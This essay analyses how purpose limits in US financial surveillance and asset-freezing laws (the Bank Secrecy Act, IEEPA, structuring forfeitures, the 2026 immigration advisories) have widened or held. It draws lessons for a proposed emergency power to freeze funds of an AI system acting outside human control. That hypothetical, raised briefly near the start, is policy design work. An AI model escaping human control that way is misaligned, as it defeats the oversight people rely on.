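# Purpose limits in financial surveillance and asset-freezing laws, and what their record means for an AI emergency freeze power

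## What a purpose limit is and how to tell whether it held

Governments can make banks report what customers do with their money, and they can order everyone to stop dealing with that money. Legislatures usually grant these powers for a stated reason, such as catching drug traffickers or cutting off terrorists, and occasionally forbid officials to use them for anything else. A purpose limit is a legal rule that confines a power, or a body of data, to stated purposes. Reuse means using the power or data for a purpose other than the one for which the government first obtained it. Reuse can be lawful, depending on how the limit is worded and who has changed it since.

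An AI emergency freeze power would be a standing legal power to freeze funds that an AI system controls while acting outside human control. Officials would have to use it quickly and on little evidence. A power designed for that would work just as well against a protest group or a struggling bank, so the law would need to limit the purposes for which officials could use it.

### Reporting money and freezing it

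The main American reporting law is the much-amended Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) of 1970, which requires financial institutions to keep records and report transactions to the government. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, collects and stores the reports and runs a government-wide service for accessing them, according to FinCEN's *What We Do*. Institutions file a confidential suspicious activity report (SAR) when they suspect that a transaction is linked to crime; for banks, the duty starts at $5,000. They file a currency transaction report (CTR) for cash transactions above $10,000 in a day, whether or not they suspect a crime. FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2025* reports that institutions filed 4.8 million SARs and 21.5 million CTRs that year.

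A different Treasury office, the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), administers US sanctions and handles asset freezes. A freeze, or "blocking" in US law, is an order that stops anyone from dealing with an asset but leaves its owner with title to it. According to OFAC's public guidance, the owner of a blocked account cannot withdraw or transfer any of the money without OFAC's permission. A designation is the official act of naming a person or group whose assets the government will freeze. OFAC designates those who meet set criteria and publishes their names.

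Seizure goes further than freezing because the authority takes control of the asset, though not yet ownership. Forfeiture, which many countries call confiscation, ends the owner's rights to the asset. OECD guidance on tax crime describes it as a permanent deprivation that generally comes after the final outcome of a case. Because a freeze formally takes nothing permanently, legislatures let officials impose one early and on less proof. But a freeze lasts as long as the order behind it, which can be decades, so to the owner it can seem little different from forfeiture.

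### Where a limit can sit

A drafter can apply a purpose limit to four things: the event that triggers the power, the persons it covers, the measures it allows, and the later use of anything obtained under it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977, the legal basis for most US asset freezes, has good examples of the first three.

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), in the *War and National Defense* title of the U.S. Code, the President may use the Act's powers only after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. The same section bars using the powers "for any other purpose". A trigger like this is only as strict as the judgement of whoever decides whether it has been met, and under IEEPA the President both declares the emergency and uses the powers.

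Under a passage quoted in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the President may act on property in which "any foreign country or a national thereof" has any interest. This limit on persons excludes purely domestic property, but "any interest" is broad. Limits on persons also tend to extend to companies those persons own. Under OFAC's "50 Percent Rule", a company is blocked if blocked persons own half of it or more, even if the company itself is not on any list.

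IEEPA lists the measures it allows as nine verbs, including "nullify, void, prevent or prohibit". A law can also exclude measures. Some sanctions programmes exempt personal communications, humanitarian donations and travel, so a designated person may lose the use of a bank account and still receive letters.

Limits on later use matter most for data, because a report can still be read long after the investigation that prompted it. The *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010) lets the US Treasury search European payment messages from the SWIFT network, but requires that the data be "processed exclusively for" work against terrorism and its financing.

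The word to look for in a purpose clause is "exclusively." The Bank Secrecy Act's purpose clause in the U.S. Code has no such word. It only lists the investigations and proceedings for which reports should be "highly useful," which guides readers of the statute but forbids nothing. The strictest laws name the excluded uses. *The Evolution and Interpretation of "Statistical Purposes"* (2026) traces how Congress, in a 2002 statute, defined the nonstatistical uses of identifiable data as "any administrative, regulatory, law enforcement, adjudicatory, or other purpose" that affects a particular respondent. A tax inspector can't use someone's survey answers under such a law, because it names that kind of work among the prohibited purposes.

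European data protection law takes a looser approach. A body that collects personal data must first define its purpose, and it may not then process the data in ways incompatible with that purpose. Lawyers can argue about what counts as compatible. The rule also has recognised exceptions, and *Reviving Purpose Limitation and Data Minimisation in Data-Driven Systems* (2021) lists scientific research, statistics and the consent of the person concerned.

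### How a limit fails

Sometimes the legislature amends the limit. Congress widened the Bank Secrecy Act regime in 1986, during the War on Drugs, and again in 2001, after the September 11 attacks, as the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Casting a Wide Net* recounts. Inflation can have a similar effect without a vote. The threshold for cash reports was set at $10,000 in 1970, which the Center, writing some 45 years later, estimated was equivalent to $60,000. Transactions worth much less in real terms now trigger a report.

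Officials can also reinterpret a law without changing its text. In 2025 President Trump relied on two words in IEEPA, "regulate" and "importation", to impose tariffs. No President had read the law that way in half a century, and the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the reading in February 2026. The tariffs were public and cost a lot of money. Less visible reinterpretations are easier to get away with. OFAC states in its public guidance that it can change an unpublished interpretation without first giving public notice.

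A purpose limit binds particular people, so it can lapse when data or a case passes to someone it does not bind. FinCEN gives 464 federal, state and local agencies access to its search tool, and in fiscal 2025 it responded to 1,115 requests from counterparts abroad, whose conduct US statutes do not directly govern. Legislatures can set conditions on such transfers. The Right to Financial Privacy Act of 1978 (U.S. Code, *Use of information*, 2021) requires an agency that passes on a customer's bank records to certify in writing that there is reason to believe they are relevant to a legitimate law enforcement inquiry, or to certain terrorism-related intelligence work, at the receiving agency. The agency must then normally send the customer a copy of the certificate within fourteen days, with a notice stating the nature of the inquiry. These conditions make sharing harder, but the agency does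 not have to certify that the new use matches the original one.

Relabelling also widens a power's reach, by moving a new target into a category whose wording and accepted meaning stay the same. For decades, drug cartels were dealt with under narcotics law. In 2025, Executive Order 14157 brought them under the heading of foreign terrorist organizations, and FinCEN began a series of meetings with banks and police to support the order. Powers that Congress had limited to terrorism could then be used against drug traffickers without being amended. The label may be fair, given what some cartels do, but a limit based on a category can be no stricter than the test for adding groups to it.

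Amendment differs from the other three because it breaks no rule. A legislature that votes in public to widen a power has the authority to change the limit. An official who stretches the meaning of a word, or routes data around a restriction, evades a rule that is still in force.

People disagree about whether the open vote counts as failure. On one view, it is democracy correcting itself, because threats change and an elected body should be able to decide that a tool for catching tax evaders should also be used to catch terrorists. The Bipartisan Policy Center, which is critical of the BSA's growth, accepts that each expansion answered a new and dangerous threat, but objects that the history contains no reasoning about where expansion should stop. Once the reporting system exists, each addition takes little effort and no single vote reconsiders the whole system, so people who accepted the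 original power because of its limit never get to withdraw their acceptance.

The same dispute appears in the literature on DNA databases. In *It all happened so slowly*, Dahl and Sætnan (2009) used government documents, parliamentary debates and interviews to study Norway's database, which had grown considerably in September 2008. Public debate had taken place, but they still asked what safeguards would make such growth governable. *Mission Creep in Newborn Screening and DNA Forensics*, a reply to another scholar in the Texas Law Review, rejects the claim that expansion can promote justice, on the ground that the harms would fall disproportionately on minorities. A majority vote does not answer that objection, since the people harmed may be the ones who lost the vote.

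It makes sense to record amendment and evasion separately. Officials may have obeyed a limit at every stage, but if it was amended, it still gave the public no lasting assurance. Anyone considering a new power because of a promised limit has reason to care about both.

### Function creep

Scholars of technology call much of this function creep. Hundreds of publications a year used the phrase, but Koops (2021) found that nobody had written a paper on the concept. *The concept of function creep* defines it as "an imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change in a data-processing system's proper ...". In other words, each step looks like a little more of the same, but the result is a different activity, and the argument that should have accompanied the change never took place. The term is pejorative, and Koops thinks this is part of its use, because people who call something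 function creep are demanding the missing argument. He relates function creep to ratchet effects, in which a change is easy to make and hard to undo.

Function creep and the failure of a purpose limit overlap but are not the same. Function creep can occur in a system that no law limits, and a purpose limit can fail in one conspicuous step, as IEEPA's would have if the courts had upheld the tariffs. Koops defined function creep as a change in data-processing systems, so applying the term to freezes stretches it a little.

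In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, Kornweitz argues that the idea of function creep excuses designers too easily, because algorithmic systems are built to be repurposed and the term treats their normal operation as an accident. Kornweitz adds that broad police and intelligence mandates let agencies override purpose limits in the name of national security. This is a strong argument against trying to prevent creep through engineering. It is weaker against legal limits, because a statute can forbid a search that a database makes easy, provided somebody enforces it.

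This problem has already come up in work on AI. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) proposes an identity system for AI agents in China, including an authority that can trace an agent to the person behind it. The paper warns that an authority set up for serious crime may come to be used for administrative infractions, civil disputes and routine surveillance, and it concedes that no technical protocol can prevent this. It relies instead on institutions that would make such creep detectable and reversible, a more modest aim than prevention and a much easier one to test.

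### Telling whether a limit held

We can mostly tell whether a purpose limit held by asking whether its text changed, whether actual uses stayed within it, who could check, and what happened after a breach.

The statute shows whether a limit's wording has changed, but not whether practice still follows it, because relabelling can change the practice while leaving the words intact. A check on use should be judged by whether the checker is independent of the user and whether the check comes before or after the use. Under the SWIFT agreement, Europol, the EU's police agency, must verify each American request before it becomes binding. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checks afterwards. It examined CTRs and recommended that FinCEN take steps to reduce the number that go unused. When a limit is breached, a court order that ends the practice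 counts for more than an apology after which the practice continues.

Evidence about actual use is poor and skewed, because abuses come to light mainly through lawsuits and leaks. Two small businesses could bring one of the tariff cases because anyone who pays a tariff knows about it. If an officer looks up a suspicious activity report (SAR) about someone out of a private grudge, that person probably never finds out, because SARs are confidential. Much of what the public knows about SARs comes from the FinCEN Files, a 2020 investigation by BuzzFeed News and the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists based on a large leak of the reports. Sources told the reporters that nobody reads most SARs.

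FinCEN has also had trouble seeing how SARs are used. CUCollaborate's *GAO*, a credit-union trade report on a Government Accountability Office audit, states that FinCEN officials could not supply comprehensive data on the impact of SARs because they were not sure how other agencies used them. FinCEN has since published more, including a fiscal 2025 survey of about 1,400 users of its search tool, 91% of whom found the data valuable for detecting and deterring illicit activity. The published results don't show whether searches were proper, because they cover only value and an improper search can still be valuable.

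Compliance is just as hard to see. An officer who considers an improper search and decides against it leaves no trace, so an absence of reported misuse is consistent with both a well-kept limit and well-hidden misuse. Even rare misuse could involve many searches, because authorised users ran more than 63.9 million searches of BSA data in fiscal 2025. If one in a thousand had been improper (an invented rate, since nobody has published a real one), that would be nearly 64,000 in a year, and none of them need have reached a court.

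The record on freezing is more reliable than the record on data because freezes leave more evidence. OFAC publishes the names of the people it designates, whoever holds blocked property must report it within ten business days, and the owner finds out as soon as a payment fails. For both freezing and data, the known abuses give only a minimum count, and nobody can calculate a rate of abuse from them.

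## How the purposes of the Bank Secrecy Act widened

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, sixteen years before the Money Laundering Control Act made money laundering a federal crime. The purposes written into the 1970 law were already much broader than laundering. People who object to American bank reporting often get this order wrong, describing the Bank Secrecy Act as a law against money laundering that spread to everything else.

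### The statement of purpose, 1970 to 2020

The 1970 Act had separate parts on keeping records and filing reports, with almost identical statements of purpose. The statement on records is still in force, in the U.S. Code's *Congressional findings and declaration of purpose* (2023). It calls for records and reports with "a high degree of usefulness in criminal, tax, or regulatory investigations or proceedings" and does not mention laundering.

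Those words leave out very little. "Criminal" covers every crime. "Tax" covers people who made a mistake on a return but committed no crime, and "regulatory" covers the work of agencies that license or inspect businesses. In 1970, an official would have been clearly outside the clause only when doing something like intelligence work or snooping on a neighbour. Even snooping would not have broken the clause, because it doesn't forbid any use of a report.

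Congress could write a stricter rule when it wanted one. Another section of the Act, as codified in the U.S. Code, lets Treasury examine a bank's records or summon its officers "only in connection with investigations for the purpose of civil enforcement" of the Act and a few related banking laws, so Treasury cannot use that summons to build a drug case.

In October 2001 the USA PATRIOT Act added intelligence and counterintelligence work "to protect against international terrorism" to the purposes in the clause on reports. The old wording had not covered this use. An investigation normally starts from a suspect or an event, but intelligence analysis may have neither. According to the notes in the U.S. Code, the amendment also applied to reports that banks had already filed. Intelligence analysts could therefore use a bank's 1995 report of a customer's cash deposit, even though the clause covered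 only criminal, tax and regulatory matters when the bank filed it.

The PATRIOT Act allowed Congress to end the law's whole money-laundering title by joint resolution, with fast-track consideration, from October 1, 2004, the first day of fiscal year 2005. Congress repealed that provision eleven weeks later, on December 17, 2004, and worded the repeal to take effect as if it had been part of the 2001 law. Anyone who accepted the 2001 expansion because Congress would review it after a few years was let down. The provision was weak even before the repeal, since the powers would have continued unless Congress voted to end them.

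The latest version comes from the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, which became law on January 1, 2021. It replaced the single sentence with five purposes, listed in the U.S. Code's *Records and Reports on Monetary Instruments Transactions* (2020). The first is the old purpose, slightly expanded. The others are preventing money laundering and terrorist financing, tracking criminal money, assessing the risks that financial institutions face, and setting up ways for institutions and government to share information. The Congressional Research Service (2022) described these aims as additions to the declaration of purpose, which means money laundering was added half a century after the Act began.

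Two small edits in the 2020 text may matter more than the new headings. Congress dropped "international" from "international terrorism", so the clause now also supports intelligence work against domestic groups. It also added "risk assessments" to the purposes that reports should serve. A risk assessment can cover a financial product or a whole class of customers, even when no one suspects any of those customers of wrongdoing.

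Critics can still object to the growth of reporting duties, even if the Act's purposes were so broad in 1970 that defenders can fairly say they had little room to widen. FinCEN's timeline of the Act shows this growth. In 1992 Congress required suspicious activity reporting, so banks had to report on the basis of their own suspicion as well as the size of a cash payment. Money transmitters came under the suspicious activity rules around 2000. Casinos, securities brokers, currency dealers, futures merchants, insurers and mutual funds followed between 2002 and 2006, and non-bank mortgage lenders in 2012. Each entry in the timeline pairs a rule with the need that justified it, such as "Jewelry industry needs protection against financial crime". Very few entries reduce anyone's duties, and the clearest example is the 2009 simplification of exemptions from cash reporting.

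### How suspected laundering covers most serious crime

A tighter clause that confined bank reports to suspected money laundering would have done less to keep the system narrow than it might seem, because American law defines laundering broadly.

The main money laundering offence is in section 1956 of the federal criminal code. A person commits it by carrying out a financial transaction with the proceeds of "specified unlawful activity", with a further aim such as promoting the underlying crime or hiding where the money came from. Specified unlawful activity means any crime on a statutory list, so the reach of the offence depends on the length of the list.

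The list is very long, partly because it automatically includes every crime that can support a charge under RICO, the federal racketeering law that Congress wrote for organised crime (Congressional Research Service, *Money Laundering*). In 2015, the RICO list in the U.S. Code included extortion, illegal gambling, slavery and trafficking, murder for hire, fraud involving visas and other immigration documents, and every "federal crime of terrorism".

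Borrowing also lets the laundering list grow without anyone voting on laundering. Theft of trade secrets is not listed with those crimes in the 2015 text, but it is in a newer text of the U.S. Code. The amendment that added it was to the racketeering law, but it also meant that a person could launder the proceeds of stolen trade secrets, which gave banks' compliance staff another crime to look out for.

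To convict someone of money laundering, prosecutors must show that the money came from a listed crime, but the defendant need only have known that it came from "some form of unlawful activity". Bank staff, who know even less, see a customer paying in cash at several branches and usually cannot tell whether the customer is a bookmaker, a trafficker or a thief. They can report suspected laundering without having any particular crime in mind.

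A companion offence, section 1957, requires no further aim. It covers depositing or spending more than $10,000 of the proceeds of a listed crime, and carries up to ten years in prison. Most people who make a lot of money from a listed crime will eventually put it in a bank or buy a car with it, so most of them will also commit a laundering offence.

The duty to report also extends beyond money laundering. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024) describes SARs as covering suspicious transactions that involve a "possible violation of law or regulation". A breach of a regulation need not be a crime or produce any proceeds. The statute that lets Treasury impose compliance programmes is equally open-ended, because it covers guarding against "other forms of illicit finance" without listing them.

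There is a decent argument for this breadth. Laundering laws are meant to stop criminals from enjoying what they take, and it would be odd to prosecute the bankers of drug dealers but protect the bankers of fraudsters. But the breadth creates a problem for anyone drafting a purpose limit, because "only for money laundering" sounds narrow but in American law covers most serious crimes that make money.

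### The threshold that stayed at $10,000

Inflation has also widened cash reporting. The 1970 Act set no dollar threshold, and Treasury chose $10,000 in a regulation it finalised in 1972. According to GAO, the threshold would have been about $72,880 in 2023 if it had kept up with inflation. A payment that just triggers a report today is worth about $1,370 in 1972 money. Treasury would probably have struggled to defend a threshold that low in 1972 as a way of finding "highly useful" information about criminals.

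Institutions filed roughly 167 million CTRs in fiscal years 2014 to 2023, and annual filings have risen by about 62% since fiscal 2002. GAO says only that inflation may have contributed to the rise. More kinds of business now have to file, and since 1987 institutions have had to add together related cash transactions made on the same day. But GAO also estimates that adjusting the reporting threshold for inflation would have cut filings by at least 90% in every year since 2014, which would have eliminated about 150 million of the 167 million reports.

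Law enforcement agencies looked at about 5.4% of the CTRs from those ten years through FinCEN's own search system. GAO found in 2020 that many agencies still regard CTRs as an important source. Supporters of the low threshold can also answer that investigators cannot know in advance which report will matter, but that argument would justify any lower threshold equally well, including one of $1,000.

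Congress noticed the problem and, in the 2020 Act, told Treasury to review the threshold and report back by January 2022. The figure was still $10,000 when GAO published its audit in December 2024. A drafter who wants a money threshold to act as a limit has to index it to inflation from the start.

### When avoiding a report became the offence

People can avoid a report by keeping each cash transaction under the fixed reporting threshold, so the Act bans "structuring", which means splitting up transactions for that purpose. Someone who has $18,000 in cash and deposits $9,000 on Monday and $9,000 on Tuesday so that the bank will not file a CTR has committed a federal crime, even if the money came from a legal source.

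The government must prove that the person split the transactions, knew that banks must report cash above $10,000, and meant to avoid the report. In *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994), the Supreme Court also required proof that the person knew structuring was illegal, but Congress removed that requirement by deleting the word "willfully" from the statute. Any property involved in structuring is subject to seizure and forfeiture. Under civil forfeiture, the government can take it without charging anyone with a crime.

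Carole Hinders ran a cash-only Mexican restaurant in Arnolds Park, Iowa, and often deposited her takings in smaller sums. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) seized her bank account for alleged structuring. It made the same allegation against the Hirsch brothers, who supplied sweets and snacks to convenience stores on Long Island, and seized more than $446,000 from them. The IRS charged none of them with a crime, and all eventually got their money back. Both cases come from the Institute for Justice's *Beyond Taxes*. The Institute, a libertarian law firm that campaigns against forfeiture, represented Hinders and the Hirsches, and it had good reason to pick sympathetic clients.

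The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the watchdog over the IRS, then checked whether such cases were typical. TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017) used a random sample of 306 from 431 investigations in fiscal years 2012 to 2014 in which the IRS had seized assets through civil forfeiture, mainly for structuring. The auditors dropped five that did not belong in the sample and could not tell where the money came from in another 23. They found evidence of an illegal source or other illegal activity in 26 of the remaining 278. The other 252, or 91% of the 278, involved money from legal sources.

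The legal share would still have been 84% even if the money in all 23 unclear cases had been criminal. Tax is a stronger reason for doubt, since people also split deposits to hide income, and the auditors thought the transaction patterns in many cases might indicate tax avoidance. But the IRS established a tax violation in only 21 of the 252 cases. In the other 231, there was no evidence of any offence apart from the structuring itself, and the government kept $17.1 million from those cases.

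The investigators' methods help explain the result. They relied mainly on bank records to show probable cause, seized the money, and usually interviewed the owner afterwards, often on the same day and before the owner knew of the seizure. They then used the owner's answers as proof of knowledge and intent. In 54 investigations owners gave a realistic explanation, and in 43 of those TIGTA found no sign that anyone had considered it. Some federal prosecutors encouraged what they called "quick hit" seizures, which ended in a fast settlement and freed staff for the next case. Only one of the 252 owners took her case as far as a judge's decision, and she won because the government had missed a filing deadline.

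Money may also have played a part. State and local agencies that helped with a case could ask for up to 80% of the proceeds. Of the $57.5 million forfeited in structuring cases from fiscal 2012 to 2015, $25.3 million went to other agencies.

All of this was lawful, as TIGTA acknowledged, but the investigators had abandoned the programme's stated purpose. The IRS manual described forfeiture as a tool to "disrupt and dismantle criminal enterprises", and the reporting rules existed to help the government find crime. In most of the sampled cases, the government was enforcing the reporting rules for their own sake. The manual's statement of purpose did not prevent this, because managers were not collecting the information they needed to see what kinds of cases their offices were bringing.

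Publicity had more effect. On October 17, 2014, shortly before a critical *New York Times* article, the IRS announced that it would stop seizing funds in "legal source" structuring cases unless the circumstances were exceptional and a senior official approved. It had previously offered only partial relief to first offenders whose money came from legal sources. Investigations with civil structuring seizures fell from 171 in fiscal 2014 to 22 in fiscal 2015. After two congressional hearings, the IRS wrote to about 1,860 people who might have a claim to forfeited property. The Department of Justice (2018) told Congress that it had reviewed 256 petitions for the return of money. By the Institute for Justice's count, the IRS itself voluntarily returned over $9.9 million to 174 owners.

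In July 2019 Congress put the new policy into law. The IRS may now seize property for structuring only if the property came from an illegal source or if someone structured the funds to conceal a different crime. The agency must make a good-faith effort to find the owners and notify them within 30 days. If an owner requests a hearing in time, the IRS must return the property unless a court finds probable cause, normally within another 30 days. The law combines a purpose limit with a procedure, and judging by the numbers, the limit has held. The Institute for Justice, which had to sue for the IRS's forfeiture database, found that structuring fell from over 25% of the agency's seizures in 2012 to 0.5% in 2019.

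The statute deserves only some of the credit, since most of the fall happened years before it passed. It did make the change more durable, because a new head of criminal investigations cannot undo a statute with a memo. But it restricts only seizures "by the Internal Revenue Service". It leaves the general forfeiture power as it was and does not bind other federal agencies that investigate financial crime. Splitting deposits of honestly earned money to avoid a report is still a crime, and a court must still order forfeiture after a conviction.

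### Bank reports and immigration

The widest recent expansion of the Act's use began with businesses that send money abroad. On November 28, 2025, FinCEN (2025) issued an alert urging money services businesses, such as Western Union and MoneyGram, to watch for suspicious cross-border transfers "involving illegal aliens". PYMNTS's *FinCEN Urges Money Services to Be Extra Vigilant in Cross-Border Remittances* quotes the alert as including "the cross-border transfer of funds derived from unlawful employment" in the activity to report, which covers wages that an unlawfully employed farm worker sends to family abroad.

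Reason's *The Trump Admin Wants Western Union and MoneyGram To Report on Immigrants* (2025), from a libertarian magazine, accused FinCEN of using PATRIOT Act powers to find under-the-table work. Analysts in a trade-press report, *FinCEN Targets Undocumented Migrants in Latest Advisory*, thought the alert appeared to contradict earlier guidance and could expose migrants to detention or deportation. FinCEN linked the alert to the fight against human smuggling and trafficking. It was already in court over a related order that required extra reporting from certain money services businesses along the southwest border. According to the alert, court orders had excused those in the Southern District of California and some based in Texas.

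President Trump turned to banks next, signing Executive Order 14406, "Restoring Integrity to America's Financial System", on May 19, 2026. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *EO 14406* (2026), the order mainly told Treasury to warn financial institutions about the risks from "non-work authorized populations and their employers", with red flags for activities such as payroll tax evasion, off-the-books wages and forced labour. Beyond reporting, the order addressed the risks of foreign consular identity cards in customer identification, and directed the consumer finance regulator to consider treating possible deportation as a factor in whether a borrower can repay a loan, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026).

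Banks had feared something harsher. Earlier reports had suggested that the White House would make them collect every customer's citizenship status, and the industry lobbied against this for months, citing cost and paperwork. Hussein and Sweet (2026), in *Treasury warns banks of 'red flags'*, conclude that the banks appear to have won that argument. The purpose clause played no visible part in restraining the White House.

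On June 5, 2026, FinCEN issued the warning that the order called for, advisory FIN-2026-A002, jointly with three banking regulators and in coordination with the IRS. Most of its 18 red flags describe payroll fraud. Typical examples are a small building firm that writes many cheques for under $1,000 to different people, and a large company whose payroll taxes look far too low for its workforce. Many of the flags build on FinCEN's August 2023 notice about payroll tax evasion in construction, which came well before the current immigration campaign.

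Some of the flags are about the customer's status more than any scheme. Three mention customers who open accounts with a non-US passport or an Individual Taxpayer Identification Number (ITIN), which the IRS issues to foreigners who must deal with the tax system but cannot get a Social Security number. One describes someone who works in farming, construction, domestic service, hospitality or staffing, opens an account with an ITIN, and uses the account for little besides sending money abroad. A customer can fit that description without committing fraud. FinCEN does caution that no single flag is decisive, that no type of customer carries a uniform level of risk, and that the flags create no new legal duties.

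The treatment of ITINs goes further than the red flags. Federal rules require a bank to collect an identifying number from each customer and count an ITIN as a taxpayer number, so a bank can lawfully open an account with one. The advisory leaves that rule in place but encourages banks to consider whether an ITIN used instead of a Social Security number "may be a relevant risk factor". It adds that such use may call for enhanced due diligence, meaning closer checks on the customer. The agencies correctly stress that the IRS issues ITINs solely for tax purposes and that they are not evidence of legal status. But a number the government created so that people could pay tax is now a possible sign that they are working illegally, which gives people who learn this a reason to avoid getting one.

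Treasury's defence rests on identity theft, payroll fraud and cartel finance. In *FinCEN Asks Financial Institutions to Detect and Report Illicit Activity*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused "illegal aliens" of abusing financial institutions "to steal billions of dollars from hardworking American taxpayers". The evidence of payroll fraud is solid. Two Honduran nationals received prison sentences in April 2026 for running shell companies that cashed about $89 million in cheques for construction subcontractors. The scheme cost the government more than $38 million. FinCEN also counted over $2.5 billion in suspicious activity that institutions linked to such schemes in 2025, though most of it is unproven.

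Identity theft is a less convincing reason for involving banks, though it also has victims, who can face higher tax bills or lose benefits because someone else is earning under their Social Security number. The advisory's main example is a man who used another person's details to get a job at a fire-equipment company, and no bank appears in the account of his case.

The cartel argument has the weakest support of the three. FinCEN writes that unlawfully obtained wages can "in certain instances" help to finance transnational criminal organisations, some of which the government has designated as terrorists. For that claim it cites a presidential proclamation, a White House fact sheet and an executive order. FinCEN's own analysis of bank reports better supports a narrower claim, that some of the labour brokers who run payroll schemes may also launder money for drug traffickers. That would justify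 close attention to the brokers, but it is little evidence about the people they pay.

Hussein and Sweet, however, point out that there are no reliable public figures on the risk posed by customers without legal status, because banks have never recorded citizenship or immigration status. They also think the order and the advisory discourage these people from using the financial system. If that happens, the policy will work against the Act's older purposes, because wages that move in cash produce fewer bank records for tax and criminal investigators.

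None of this clearly falls outside the statement of purpose, even in its 1970 form. Payroll tax evasion is a tax matter. Using a stolen Social Security number is a crime, and knowingly hiring unauthorised workers has been unlawful since 1986. Deporting a worker is harder to fit under "criminal, tax, or regulatory" proceedings, but a government lawyer could argue that immigration control is a kind of regulation. The advisory makes its wider aim explicit, describing itself as part of a "whole-of-government effort" and citing the administration's drive to deport millions of people. It asks banks to put a key term in the relevant SARs, which makes the reports easy to find later, and encourages banks and the public to send tips about employers straight to Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

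How much banks will change is uncertain. Sanneh (2026), in *Compliance expectations muddied with immigration advisory*, reported on June 12 that regulators were not requiring banks to verify citizenship, but that nobody yet knew how the guidance would alter what examiners expect, especially of smaller banks. Banks have an incentive to be cautious, because the law protects them from civil liability for filing a SAR, while a bank that ignores a published red flag may have to explain itself to the regulators who signed the advisory. A compliance officer at a small bank could reasonably read "may be a relevant risk factor" as an instruction.

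## Who may use bank reports once they are filed

When a bank files a report, it goes into a FinCEN database with every other Bank Secrecy Act report. The bank's reason for filing does not restrict how the report can be used later. If a bank reports a farm worker because of the June 2026 advisory, a detective with access can find the report while investigating an unrelated theft.

Section 5319 of title 31 of the U.S. Code governs who may have the reports. When the head of an agency asks, Treasury must make them available to the agency "for a purpose that is consistent with this subchapter", meaning the Act's reporting provisions. This limit is firmer than the Act's statement of purpose, which forbids nothing. But that statement determines which purposes are consistent, so the limit excludes very little.

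### Access agreements and the portal

An agency that wants to search the reports itself signs a memorandum of understanding with FinCEN that sets the terms for using them. Its staff can then search the whole database through a website called BSA Portal. According to GAO's *Anti-Money Laundering* (2020), 318 of the 464 agencies with such agreements in December 2018 were law enforcement agencies, and the others included banking regulators and intelligence agencies.

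FinCEN refused about 39% of the 103 applications for direct access to bank reports that it received from 2015 through 2018. In 2018, fewer than 1% of local law enforcement agencies had direct access. The rest can ask FinCEN, or a coordinating agency in their state, to search on their behalf. Agencies with access must run background checks on new users. Every year FinCEN inspects the law enforcement agencies that have access, and it monitors searches for irregular use.

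These controls probably deter much idle snooping. But FinCEN also wants agencies to search the reports more. Its director said in December 2019 that agencies must use them to the greatest extent possible, and GAO recommended that FinCEN promote them to police forces without access. That goal makes FinCEN a poor judge of whether a search was necessary and, unlike with SWIFT data, no outsider supervises each search.

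For the same 2020 report, GAO surveyed investigators, analysts and prosecutors at six federal agencies about the crimes for which they had used BSA reports. Among those who had worked on each type of crime, an estimated 89% had used the reports for fraud, 86% for money laundering, 74% for drug trafficking and 69% for organised crime. The shares were lower for human trafficking (27%), human smuggling (25%) and the spread of weapons of mass destruction (14%). The similar figures for fraud and money laundering are what the 1970 wording would lead one to expect. The survey asked only about criminal work, so it could not have detected personal misuse, such as an officer looking up a former spouse.

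Bank reports often go unmentioned in the court cases they help build. An investigator who finds a SAR learns which bank the suspect uses, and the bank must hand over the SAR's supporting documents on request, without a subpoena. The prosecutor may receive the account records but not the report that led to them. Officials from four agencies told GAO for its 2024 audit that they do not mention CTRs in court records or warrants. A defendant who doesn't know about a report cannot argue that someone used it for the wrong purpose, so judges get few chances to decide what counts as a "consistent" purpose.

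### Copies outside FinCEN's control

As of March 2023, nine federal agencies had little need for the portal because they had agreements to download BSA data in bulk to their own computers, where they can combine it with other databases. GAO names six of them: the FBI, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), Customs and Border Protection, the IRS's criminal investigators, the Justice Department's organised crime and drug task forces, and the Secret Service, which was still setting up its system. The other three were intelligence agencies or had a classified agreement.

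FinCEN does not track how these agencies use the data internally. The agreements require the agencies to keep access logs, but each agency holds the logs of its own searches. The FBI did not give GAO, which audits for Congress, the report numbers it needed to compare the FBI's records with those of other agencies, and ICE did not provide them for its older system. GAO therefore could not establish how many different reports people had opened, and it had little hope of establishing why they had opened them.

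Agencies' copies of reports can also remain after FinCEN restricts access to the originals. In August 2023, Treasury's Inspector General found that FinCEN had not made sure that every bulk-download agency removed records FinCEN had suppressed as inaccurate, duplicative or sensitive. Since June 2024, portal users have been able to see currency transaction reports only from the current year and the previous ten, but the FBI, ICE and Customs and Border Protection keep their copies indefinitely. ICE told GAO that it was working on a time limit.

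ICE's copy of the BSA data matters for the immigration campaign because ICE both investigates financial crime and deports people. Whether its deportation officers can use the data depends on ICE's agreement with FinCEN and how ICE interprets that agreement. The data is already on ICE's computers, so a new use would require no new transfer that anyone could notice and challenge.

### Usage figures, and the ones that are missing

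Agencies looked at 5.4% of CTRs, or roughly nine million reports, through the portal in fiscal years 2014 to 2023. That figure excludes access through internal systems. When GAO included those systems for fiscal 2023 alone, it found that agencies had accessed less than 3% of the CTRs filed since 2014.

GAO calls the remaining reports unused, which is fair if use means that a person read them. But FBI officials had told GAO for the 2020 report that the bureau electronically searches all BSA reports on its own system, partly to identify new cases. Every month it also looks for reports that match open cases and emails the results to the agents. People may never have read most CTRs, but the FBI's software has searched them, which also matters for privacy.

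The counts can be too low or too high. The portal does not record an access when a user reads a CTR's details on the summary page of search results. The IRS investigators' system records an access whenever a page containing CTR information loads, even if nobody looks at that information.

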